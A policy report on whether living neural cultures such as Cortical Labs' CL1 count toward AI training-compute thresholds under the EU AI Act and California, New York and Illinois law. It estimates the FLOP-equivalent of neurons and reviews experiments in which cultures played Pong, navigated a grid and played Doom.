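California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York passed a different law, the RAISE Act, then rewrote it to follow California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, "closely mirrors" California's framework, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

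| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be a model | Not defined; an AI system must be machine-based | "Engineered or machine-based system" | Same as California | Not defined; AI must be machine-based |
| Threshold | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Operations counted | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
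| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Same | Same |
| Can the law cover a model below the threshold? | Yes, by capabilities or designation | No | No | No |

California's definition of a model is the easiest for a biological computer to meet, because the system can be either "engineered" or a machine. A CL1 is plainly engineered, even if someone might dispute that living neurons are a machine. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same wording.

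Illinois law is a little narrower. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't define "artificial intelligence model", and it takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the state's earlier *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act*, which refers only to "a machine-based system". An Illinois court would have to decide whether neurons on electrodes qualify, and the Commission's view might inform that decision but wouldn't bind the court. The court would probably decide that they do, given how much of a CL1 is machinery.

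All three states also require the model to be a foundation model, meaning it learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A culture that has learned one small game meets none of these conditions. As in the EU, only a culture combined with a large conventional model could realistically meet them.

The states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, which makes it slightly easier to argue that their thresholds cover neurons. Since a spike is all or nothing, one could argue that a cell receiving spikes is adding integers, and none of the three laws defines an integer operation. But the effects of spikes differ in strength, fade within milliseconds and depend on where on the cell they arrive, so the cell isn't simply counting them. A court would probably give "integer operation" its usual meaning in computing, a step that a processor performs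 on whole numbers.

New York's RAISE Act at first used more open wording than California's law, referring to more than 10^26 "computational operations" and to computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Anyone who accepts that neurons compute could argue that neurons perform computational operations, but would still need a way to count those operations. New York lawmakers removed this possibility when they adopted California's wording, almost certainly without considering neurons.

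Under these laws, a company whose model exceeds 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. Cortical Labs would have to sell more than 14,000 CL1s in a year at around $35,000 each to exceed that revenue. Even then, the laws would apply only if it also had a model above the compute threshold.

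If a hybrid did qualify, another gap in the laws would matter. One type of critical safety incident is the theft or alteration of "model weights" that leads to death or injury, and all three laws define a weight as a "numerical parameter". Synapse strengths aren't stored as numbers, so stealing a hybrid's trained culture probably couldn't be an incident of this type, though stealing its digital part could. The reporting duty would still apply if the hybrid caused a disaster or escaped its developer's control in a way that injured someone.

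New York's RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The exemption would cover a hybrid of any size that they trained for such research.

The states can revise their definitions only with new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Floating-point and integer operations do reasonably well on both points, and any unit for neurons would have to compare well with them. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the law. It must also suggest improvements from 2028, and Illinois' emergency management agency must suggest them from 2029.

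### A hybrid example

Suppose a company trains a language model on chips and then connects it to 1,000 CL1s. An encoder turns some of the model's internal values into stimulation for the neurons, and a decoder feeds their response back into the model. The company sells the combination as one general-purpose model. The hardware figures below come from real machines, but the other numbers are invented.

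The company first trains the language model, which has 150 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives:

6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations

Living neurons are slow and tire, so the company next trains the encoder and decoder on simulated neurons. It uses 1,000 H100s for 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which gives:

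1,000 × (2 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) = 8 × 10^23 floating-point operations

Finally, the company trains with the living cultures for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Each CL1 completes ten cycles of stimulation and response per second, so there are 25 billion cycles in total. The encoder and decoder need 4 billion floating-point operations per cycle, including the adjustments to their own parameters:

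(2.5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 10^20 floating-point operations

The electronics also have to find and count the spikes. They read 60 electrodes 25,000 times a second on each machine. If each reading takes ten integer operations, the total for all machines is about 4 × 10^16 operations.

| Step | Operations | Counts in the EU? | Counts in the three states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the language model | 9 × 10^24 floating-point | Yes | Yes |
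| Training the encoder and decoder on simulated neurons | 8 × 10^23 floating-point | Yes, if they are part of the model | Probably |
| Running and adjusting the encoder and decoder with living neurons | 10^20 floating-point | Yes, if they are part of the model | Yes, as further training |
| Finding and counting spikes | 4 × 10^16 integer | No | Yes |
| Activity of the living neurons | No agreed number | No | No |
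| **Total** | | **About 9.8 × 10^24** | **About 9.8 × 10^24** |

The total is 98% of the EU threshold and just under 10% of the threshold in the three states. The company therefore doesn't trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk, and it isn't a frontier developer in any of the states.

Simulated neurons count toward the training-compute total because their operations are arithmetic on a chip, but living neurons don't, even if they do exactly the same thing. The simulated stage is therefore the only part of the work with neurons that noticeably changes the total. The real encoder and decoder add about a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold, and counting the spikes adds even less.

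The simulated stage is also the easiest to dispute. In the EU, recital 111 includes activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before release. If the trained encoder and decoder go into the finished product, the simulation's operations should count. If the company ran the simulation only to test whether the idea could work and then discarded the result, it would have a good argument for excluding them. The state laws count the original training run and later "material modifications" to a foundation model. The company could object that it trained the encoder and decoder separately, before it modified the foundation model.

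The outcome could also change if the neurons helped train the language model, for example by grading its answers, but weren't part of the finished model. The EU would probably still count the digital operations used to produce the grades, by analogy with synthetic data. The state laws don't mention data generation, so it is less clear whether those operations would count under them. The cells' own contribution would again count as zero under all of these laws.

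If the company had used chips instead of living cultures for the final stage, and this had taken 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations, its total would have been about 1.01 × 10^25. That is above the threshold, so the company would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks and either accept the extra duties or contest the presumption. Using neurons for that stage keeps its counted total below the threshold.

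The Commission could still designate the model or find that it has high-impact capabilities, but a state regulator facing the same trick at the 10^26 threshold could do neither.

In this example, though, it hardly matters that the law leaves out the neurons. The company is 2 × 10^23 operations short of the EU threshold. Its 1,000 cultures contain 200 million neurons in total, so to make up the difference, each neuron would have to count as about 400 million operations a second for the whole 29 days.

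## How much computing does a neural culture do, and can it be counted in operations?

Neurons don't do arithmetic on numbers, so we can only estimate how much arithmetic a digital machine would need to do the same work as a neural culture. A widely used estimate for the whole brain is about 12,000 floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) per neuron. The company in the hybrid example would have needed 400 million FLOP/s per neuron.

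A CL1 with 200,000 neurons is equivalent to about 2 billion FLOP/s if each neuron counts as 12,000 FLOP/s. At that rate, about 260,000 CL1s would match one chip at the main export-control limit. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Another way of counting gives a figure so high that a single CL1 would exceed the limit, but that figure reflects how hard neurons are to simulate and is a poor guide to what anyone could do with them.

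### Why neurons have no operation count

A neuron receives chemical signals at its synapses, and each signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across its membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, which travels on to the synapses of other neurons. Chance plays a part, because a spike that arrives at a synapse doesn't always release the chemical that carries the signal across. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that the exact timing of signals and the chemicals around the cell can matter too. Any FLOP/s figure for a brain therefore comes from converting these processes into arithmetic operations.

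The figure of 12,000 comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough for a bridge that does the same job, but that doesn't mean the steel bridge contains that many bricks.

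A neural culture has no known operation count, and better recordings of its neurons might not provide one. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor whose operation count was known and whose every signal they could observe. The methods found patterns in the data but gave no meaningful account of how the chip processed information.

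### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith's main method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he assumes that an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. He then counts each arriving spike as 1 to 100 operations. One operation covers the simplest model, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, while 100 allows for complications such as the way a signal's effect rises and fades over time.

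Low estimate: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High estimate: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The assumed firing rate makes a large difference to the estimate. Several older estimates assumed around 100 spikes a second, which Carlsmith considers too high because the brain couldn't supply the energy. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

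Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match what a human brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists don't agree on the answer.

Later works have mostly borrowed or adjusted his figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 because the brain is efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and notes that the question has "no canonical answer". The first two rest on Carlsmith's work, so they don't confirm it independently.

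### From a whole brain to one CL1

The best count puts the brain at about 86 billion neurons, which people often round to 100 billion. Dividing the central estimate equally among them gives:

10^15 ÷ (8.6 × 10^10) ≈ 11,600 FLOP/s per neuron

11,600 × 200,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per CL1

The main export-control limit for AI chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, which corresponds to 6 × 10^14 operations a second at 8-bit precision. That precision is a reasonable choice here because Carlsmith guesses it would be adequate for the signals at synapses.

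(6 × 10^14) ÷ (2.3 × 10^9) ≈ 260,000 CL1s per chip

A site with 1,000 CL1s would be worth about 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so reaching the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations would take:

10^25 ÷ (2.3 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^12 seconds, or about 140,000 years

Reports of the CL1's size vary between 200,000 and 800,000 neurons, and Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude. The results change accordingly:

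| Estimate for a whole brain (FLOP/s) | Neurons per CL1 | One CL1 (FLOP/s) | CL1s needed to match the chip | Time for 1,000 CL1s to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 200,000 | 2.3 × 10^7 | 26 million | 14 million years |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 2.3 × 10^9 | 260,000 | 140,000 years |
| 10^15 | 800,000 | 9.3 × 10^9 | 65,000 | 34,000 years |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 2.3 × 10^11 | 2,600 | 1,400 years |
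| 10^17 | 800,000 | 9.3 × 10^11 | 650 | 340 years |

Even in the last row, 1,000 CL1s would have the computing power of only one or two chips at the export limit. On the central estimate, the small ARM processor that runs each CL1 probably has more computing power than the machine's neurons.

A single CL1 with 200,000 neurons would match the chip only if a whole brain were equivalent to about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 2,600 times Carlsmith's high estimate, but he considers even 10^21 FLOP/s possible, though unlikely, so his report alone doesn't rule out a match.

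### Simulating neurons in detail

Another method estimates how much computing it takes to imitate a single neuron, which depends on how faithful the imitation has to be. Carlsmith gives figures for several models. The simplest common type, integrate-and-fire, adds up the inputs and fires at a threshold. It needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, about the same as the central estimate above. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. With that model, a CL1 would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, close to the figure for 200,000 neurons at Carlsmith's high estimate.

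The highest of these figures is based on a seven-layer artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that the network needs about 10 million multiply-accumulates for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in a CL1 performed that many operations, the machine would reach 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly seven times the chip at the export limit. At that rate, a thousand CL1s would pass 10^25 operations in 29 days.

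There are good reasons not to use this number for a CL1. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might suffice. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. More importantly, the amount of computing needed to predict something doesn't show what that thing can compute. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to simulate but can't do the supercomputer's other work.

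Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a direct test, teaching a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Nobody knows how much biological detail a simulation needs. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s for a human brain. They work through two models of their own and note that both leave out long-term changes in synapses, so the simulated brains couldn't form new memories. That is a serious omission for a biological computer, since learning is its main selling point. They add that synapses often account for most of the computing in a simulation, so estimates of the computing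 required are probably too low if they are based on the neuron model alone.

### Comparing a culture with a program that does the same job

Another approach is to find a conventional program that does the same job as a piece of neural tissue and count the program's operations. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that replacing the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, would take about a billion calculations a second. He scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

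The comparison is easier for a neural culture because researchers choose the task. In the food-finding game that Zhou and colleagues used, a program could look up each move in a table with three rows, one for each sensor value. Even at ten operations per move and ten moves a second, the program would need only 100 operations a second. The central estimate for a CL1 is about 20 million times higher.

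The neurons may do more than this internally. A supercomputer could play the same game, and nobody would rate it at 100 operations a second. But a supercomputer's owner can use its remaining capacity for something else. An AI chip's operations are interchangeable, so a developer can use them for a language model today and a weather forecast tomorrow. A culture's owner can't redirect its "equivalent" operations this way, so even if a CL1 is rated at 2 billion FLOP/s on paper, its neurons can't be used to do 2 billion multiplications a second.

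### Which way the errors run

Applying the brain's average computing per neuron to neurons in a dish probably overestimates how much computing they do. Carlsmith's figure is for a brain with specialised regions, shaped by evolution and years of experience. Neurons on a glass plate form a network without that organisation, and not all of the 200,000 survive. Nobody has published how many working synapses a neuron in a CL1 has, so the brain's number of synapses per neuron may also be too high for a CL1.

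The electrodes lower the usable figure further. Zhou and colleagues represent the recorded spikes as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each electrode and a column for each time step. With 60 electrodes and 25,000 readings a second, the grid can record at most 1.5 million bits (about 190 kilobytes) a second. An H100 can move 3,350 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, about 18 million times as much.

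Getting information in is harder still. The three sensor values in the food-finding game amount to less than two bits per move. Even so, Zhou and colleagues had to screen 1,296 combinations of encoding settings in more than 4,000 hours of interaction, and found 12 that worked consistently. A narrow connection limits what a user can get out of the tissue, though it doesn't reduce the activity inside it.

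Other errors make the estimate too low. TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak, whereas Carlsmith's figure uses the average firing rate of neurons, which can briefly fire hundreds of times a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes a maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second and counts 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike. Its estimate for a human brain is 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and a second calculation gives 6.24 × 10^18. With this last figure, about 41 CL1s would match the chip at the export limit, and 1,000 CL1s would need 22 years to reach 10^25 operations.

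Peak activity is a poor measure of a culture's useful work, however, because neurons all firing as fast as they could would look more like a seizure than a calculation. AI chips also fall short of their theoretical peak, but developers can often use around 40% of it in training. A neuron that can fire 300 times a second but averages one spike a second fires at about 0.3% of its peak rate.

Dividing the brain's computing equally among its neurons may also underestimate how much the CL1's cells do. About four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few inputs. Cortical neurons, like many of those in a CL1, have far more inputs. If the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex did all of the brain's computing, each would account for about 62,500 FLOP/s at the central estimate, around five times the average.

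The central estimate is probably too low for comparing theoretical peaks. It is probably much too high as a measure of the computing an AI developer could use, because that depends on the electrodes and on what the cells can learn to do.

### Is FLOPS the wrong measure?

Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, told Thought Economics that people who ask how his machine compares with an NVIDIA chip in FLOPS are "asking the wrong question". He says the brain doesn't crunch numbers, and he would rather ask what goes into a system, what should come out, and how intelligently the system gets from one to the other. He also argues that digital machines can only sample the world at fixed intervals, while living things respond to it continuously.

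Chong has a commercial interest in avoiding a measure on which his product scores so badly, but he is right that FLOP/s is a poor measure of what a culture can do. His point about sampling is weaker, because the CL1's electronics also sample at fixed intervals, so a user gets the neurons' continuous activity in the same digital form as any other signal.

His alternative is essentially a test of performance, which would be useful to a customer but less so to a regulator who wants to know before training starts whether a rule will apply. The result would also depend on the task, since a machine could do well at steering a robot and be useless for language.

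If FLOPS is the wrong measure, the usual claims about energy efficiency also lose much of their support. Talavera and Ulmann compare the brain with the Frontier supercomputer, which needs about 24.6 megawatts to perform 1.35 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They say this is comparable, "although not easily", to a brain's raw computing power. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so neurons look about a million times more efficient, but only if a brain's computing power is equivalent to around 10^18 FLOP/s.

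A CL1 doesn't have the brain's energy efficiency. A brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, while the median CL1 uses 22.7 watts for about 200,000, or roughly half a million times as much power per neuron. At the central estimate, an H100 at full power performs about 28,000 times as many operations per watt as a CL1.

### Measuring energy and speed instead

Silicon-based neuromorphic chips raise a similar problem for regulators. Many are event-driven, meaning that a part of the chip does work only when a spike reaches it, whereas an ordinary AI chip would carry out many multiplications by zero. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such hardware because it can do useful work with few or no floating-point operations.

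Their main evidence is a benchmark in which IBM's NorthPole chip and an H100 each ran a language model with three billion parameters:

| | H100 | NorthPole |
|---|---|---|
| Cards used | 1 | 16 |
| Requests processed together | 1 | 28 |
| Power per card | 700 watts | 42 watts |
| Time per token | 2.46 milliseconds | 0.988 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second per watt | 0.58 | 42.19 |

NorthPole was about 2.5 times as fast per token as the H100 and about 73 times as energy-efficient. But the energy comparison overstates NorthPole's advantage, because NorthPole processed 28 requests at once while the H100 handled one at a time to keep its response fast. This left much of the H100's capacity unused, and larger batches would have made it much more efficient.

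NorthPole is also an awkward example of hardware that escapes operation counts, because it is a digital chip that multiplies low-precision numbers, and engineers can count those multiplications. A model with three billion parameters needs about six billion operations per token on either machine. Kashif and colleagues suggest that NorthPole needed about a hundred times fewer, but their rough estimate is based on "synaptic events" and is hard to reconcile with the size of the model. The operations are on integers, so they would count under the three state laws but not in the EU. The legal thresholds also count operations used in training, whereas the benchmark ran a model that was already trained.

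Intel's Loihi 2 is a better example because it does compute with spikes. Kashif and colleagues report that it used about 0.0025 millijoules to classify one image of a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for graphics processors of similar accuracy. An operation count wouldn't show this difference in energy use. The researchers propose that regulators require makers of certain AI chips to publish the energy used for one output on a standard benchmark.

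A rough version of this calculation is possible for a CL1. In the Dresden digit experiment, each image took about 11 seconds. At the median power draw, that is:

22.7 watts × 10.8 seconds ≈ 245 joules per image

This is roughly 8,000 to 25,000 times as much energy as the graphics processors used, and about 100 million times as much as Loihi 2. The Dresden task was also easier, with only two digits to tell apart in 16-pixel images. Counting the culture's three-hour rest after each session would double the figure.

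The argument against FLOP counts applies even more strongly to living cells than to neuromorphic chips, but the proposed replacement, energy per task, works less well for them. An event-driven chip uses more energy as the number of spikes rises, so its energy use gives some indication of the work done. In a CL1, energy per task mostly measures the life support, which runs whether or not the neurons are active. The measure could help identify a future machine that had become efficient enough to matter, but we can learn little about the neurons themselves from a low score today.

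Kashif and colleagues also propose tracking the share of a chip's connections that change in a given period. A sudden rise would show that a system was still learning after its developer had declared it finished. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a digital flag whenever a connection changes, but living synapses have no such flag.

### Measuring what a culture does with its input

Researchers can measure computation in living cells without converting it into FLOPs, using a measure called information processing capacity. It treats the culture as a fixed system that transforms a stream of inputs. An experimenter stimulates the cells with random inputs, records the response, and tests how well a weighted sum of the recorded signals can reproduce various functions of the earlier inputs, such as the input three steps ago or the product of the last two. Each function gets a score between 0 and 1,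 and the capacity is the sum of these scores.

*A Unifying Framework for Information Processing in Stochastically Driven Dynamical Systems* (2019) includes an experiment of this type on cultured rat neurons, with 38,000 cells placed on each electrode array. The review *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) calls the capacity a "comprehensive metric" of what such networks can compute.

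The total can't exceed the number of independent signals the experimenter reads out. With one signal from each of a CL1's 60 usable electrodes, the maximum would be 60, however many neurons the culture contained. The measure therefore accounts for the limit set by the electrodes, which FLOP estimates leave out.

Total information processing capacity would still make a poor legal threshold because it correlates poorly with performance on particular tasks, as Hülser, Köster and colleagues (2022) found in *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity*. They got better predictions by weighting the individual scores according to the task, but a regulator using that method would have to know in advance what the machine was for.

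## What have neural cultures learned to do, and could they replace AI chips?

Neural cultures have learned to play a simplified version of *Pong* and to find food on a small grid. They improve within minutes, which is remarkable for cells in a dish, but they don't get very good. A program of a few lines would beat them at either game. In some more impressive-looking demonstrations, conventional software did some or all of the learning.

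Cultures can't replace AI chips today, and no published result suggests that they will soon. Training a large AI model takes precise arithmetic, fast memory and months of stable operation, and developers must be able to copy what the model has learned. Cultures offer none of this. They may be able to learn from very little practice, which is valuable but isn't the same as computing power.

### *Pong* in a dish

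*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) described DishBrain, a system in which human or mouse neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified *Pong*. Eight electrodes delivered the ball's position, with the choice of electrode representing its height and the pulse frequency, from 4 to 40 per second, representing its horizontal position. Firing in some parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and firing in others moved it down. The culture received a tenth of a second of regular pulses after a hit and four seconds of random pulses after a miss.

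The researchers ran 239 20-minute sessions with neurons that received the ball's position and 160 control sessions of the same length. In the controls, the paddle was connected to a dish of nutrient fluid without cells, to neurons that received no information about the ball, or to random noise from a computer. The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Only the neurons that received the ball's position improved, and by the end they had longer rallies than all the controls.

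A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Cultures improved significantly over a session only if they received the regular and random pulses. Cultures that got the ball's position but no feedback didn't learn. This is the best evidence in the paper that the neurons were responding to the consequences of their firing, not just becoming more active.

However, the human cultures started out worse than the fluid and the random noise, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Their 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they weren't 138 independent tests. The learning also didn't reliably last. Kagan and colleagues report that cultures "appeared to relearn associations with each new session", and attribute this to using cortical cells, which aren't specialised for long-term memory.

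Thirty neuroscientists rejected the paper's claim that the neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". They responded in a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon* reports that they argued that using these words had no basis in any scientific consensus and that the results were too weak for such strong conclusions. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre when the study appeared was friendlier, but also saw only simple circuit responses in it.

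Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, which the original paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They admitted leaving out some earlier research and proposed that future papers include glossaries. They defended their vocabulary but hardly discussed the strength of the data. Whether the neurons could replace chips depends partly on how much they learned, not on whether they were sentient.

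### Do neurons learn faster than software?

Researchers at Cortical Labs and their partners later compared the *Pong* cultures with three well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms. One, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. The other two, A2C and PPO, directly adjust how likely the program is to choose each action.

In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) limited each algorithm to 70 rallies to match the roughly 69 that a culture played in a session. Under this limit, the cultures had longer rallies than all three algorithms in the last fifteen minutes.

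*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports more detailed and more mixed results. The algorithms received a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, or the position of the ball alone. With both positions as input, A2C and PPO beat the human neuron cultures in the first five minutes. With the ball's position alone, A2C still had a higher share of long rallies than the human cultures at the end.

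More importantly, none of the algorithms significantly lengthened its rallies over the 70 attempts, so the cultures beat programs that had barely started to learn. This is a real finding about sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given amount of practice, but it is weak evidence of how well each system can eventually play. DQNs have long played *Pong* better than people after enough practice.

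### The navigation study

The most careful learning experiment so far is the food-finding study by Zhou and colleagues, which McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, links to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. To find out how to stimulate the cells, the researchers first varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse frequency, the strength and width of the pulses, and two settings for timing. Four values for each frequency and three for each of the other settings gave 1,296 combinations. They screened these on 16 cultures, using 30 moves per trial, and tested the best 64 on ten more cultures. Five of those ten made 150 moves without a break, and the other five made them in five episodes of 30, with two-minute rests in between. Twelve combinations were consistently better than the controls.

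With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN in the unbroken run and 1.25 times as much over the five episodes. They also scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a control that replayed recordings of spontaneous firing.

To check that the cells were responsible, Zhou and colleagues measured how often the culture's move matched the direction the sensor gave. Guessing would match 33% of the time. In the best 1% of cases, agreement rose from 39% in the first episode to 53% in the fifth, and most of the rise came in the last episode. A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells stayed at around 10%. When the researchers reassigned the recorded firing to the wrong actions, the upward trend disappeared on average.

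Choosing the best 1% after the fact also selects lucky runs. In the best 10%, agreement rose only from 35% to 42%. But the researchers made the same kind of selection for the DQN, and they report that other cultures also learned when given the best settings. Luck therefore probably explains some but not all of the result. The study is good evidence that neurons can learn a simple task within 150 moves, though they were still wrong almost half the time in the fifth episode.

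### What it means to beat a DQN

The DQN in this study was tiny, with one hidden layer of eight units. If its only input was the sensor value, it had 8 + 8 + 24 + 3 = 43 adjustable parameters. To match the cultures, it learned from each move only once, whereas a DQN normally stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly. The researchers did, however, try about 9,500 settings to find the best ones for it.

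The rule of thumb used earlier for language models, six operations per parameter for each training example, gives a rough idea of how much arithmetic the DQN needed:

| Five-episode test | Moves | Operations used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with the same practice as the culture | 150 | about 39,000 | The culture scored 1.25 times as much |
| DQN with enough practice to match the culture | at least 600 | at least 155,000 | Equal scores |
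| DQN with 1,000 episodes | 30,000 | about 7.7 million | About 75% of the highest possible score |

A phone processor can do 7.7 million operations in a small fraction of a second. The cultures needed roughly 6 to 12 seconds per move at the best settings, including feedback, so 150 moves took at least 15 minutes.

An "interaction budget" limits the number of moves but not the time, energy or arithmetic used. This makes sense when attempts must be kept few, for example because a robot could damage itself, but it is a poor way to compare neurons with AI chips, which are useful because they can make up for inefficient learning with enormous numbers of cheap operations. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is more than a billion billion times what the DQN used in its longest run. Beating this DQN is therefore almost no evidence of whether neurons could take over work on that scale.

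A simpler algorithm might have been harder for the neural cultures to beat. The sensor has three values and the agent has three moves, so a program could learn the game by filling in a table with nine entries. In 150 moves it could try each entry about 17 times. Zhou and colleagues left out such methods because they don't capture the complex learning dynamics of neural networks. That is reasonable for studying how neurons learn, but a customer would buy whatever solved the problem.

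### How much of *Doom* did the neurons learn?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs published a video of neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, there were about 200,000 cells, and they didn't play very well. The company's Alon Loeffler said they played "a lot like a beginner" (Buntz 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*).

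The documentation for the public code, SeanCole02's *doom-neuron*, explains how the system learned. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote an encoder that uses the screen image and measured distances to walls to set which electrodes fire and how strong and frequent the pulses are. The encoder is an artificial neural network, and PPO trains it by making stimulation patterns more likely if they led to more reward. The usual training method would need an equation for how the neurons respond, and nobody has one. The decoder multiplies the spike counts by a set of weights to choose an action, and by default those weights are trained too. The neurons also received feedback pulses that depended on the reward.

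The encoder, the decoder and the cells could therefore all have learned. Cole argues that the cells did the learning, because the system didn't improve when he replaced their spikes with random ones or with none. But a decoder that gets random spikes or none has no information about the game, so it would fail whether or not the cells normally learn. The test shows only that the signal passed through the culture. Fixed wires could carry it just as well, since the encoder could learn to stimulate the electrodes next to the "shoot" region whenever an enemy appeared.

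Cole's other test is better. He froze the encoder and found that the reward still improved. But he gives no figures and doesn't say whether he also froze the decoder. If he didn't, the decoder could have caused the improvement.

Buntz is more sceptical but overstates the case. He quotes a comment in the code that "the CL1 device performs NO computation", but the comment describes the program that passes signals to and from the cells. He also quotes a warning that the decoder tends to start making decisions itself, but the documentation applies that warning to an optional, more complex decoder, and the video used the simple one. At the other extreme, the project's introduction, *Welcome to DOOM Neuron*, calls the neurons "the core policy", meaning the part that decides what to do.

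The encoder almost certainly learned, the decoder probably did, and nobody has measured how much the neurons contributed. One test would be to freeze both the encoder and the decoder, as Zhou and colleagues did, and see whether the cells still improved. Another would be to replace the culture with a simple electronic circuit that passes on signals but can't learn. If the system played equally well with the circuit, the neurons would have done little more than pass on signals.

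### Combining several cultures

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, which links 15 CL1s. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that separate groups of neurons can work on different parts of a problem. MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026) explains that the system is also meant to make up for differences between individual cultures.

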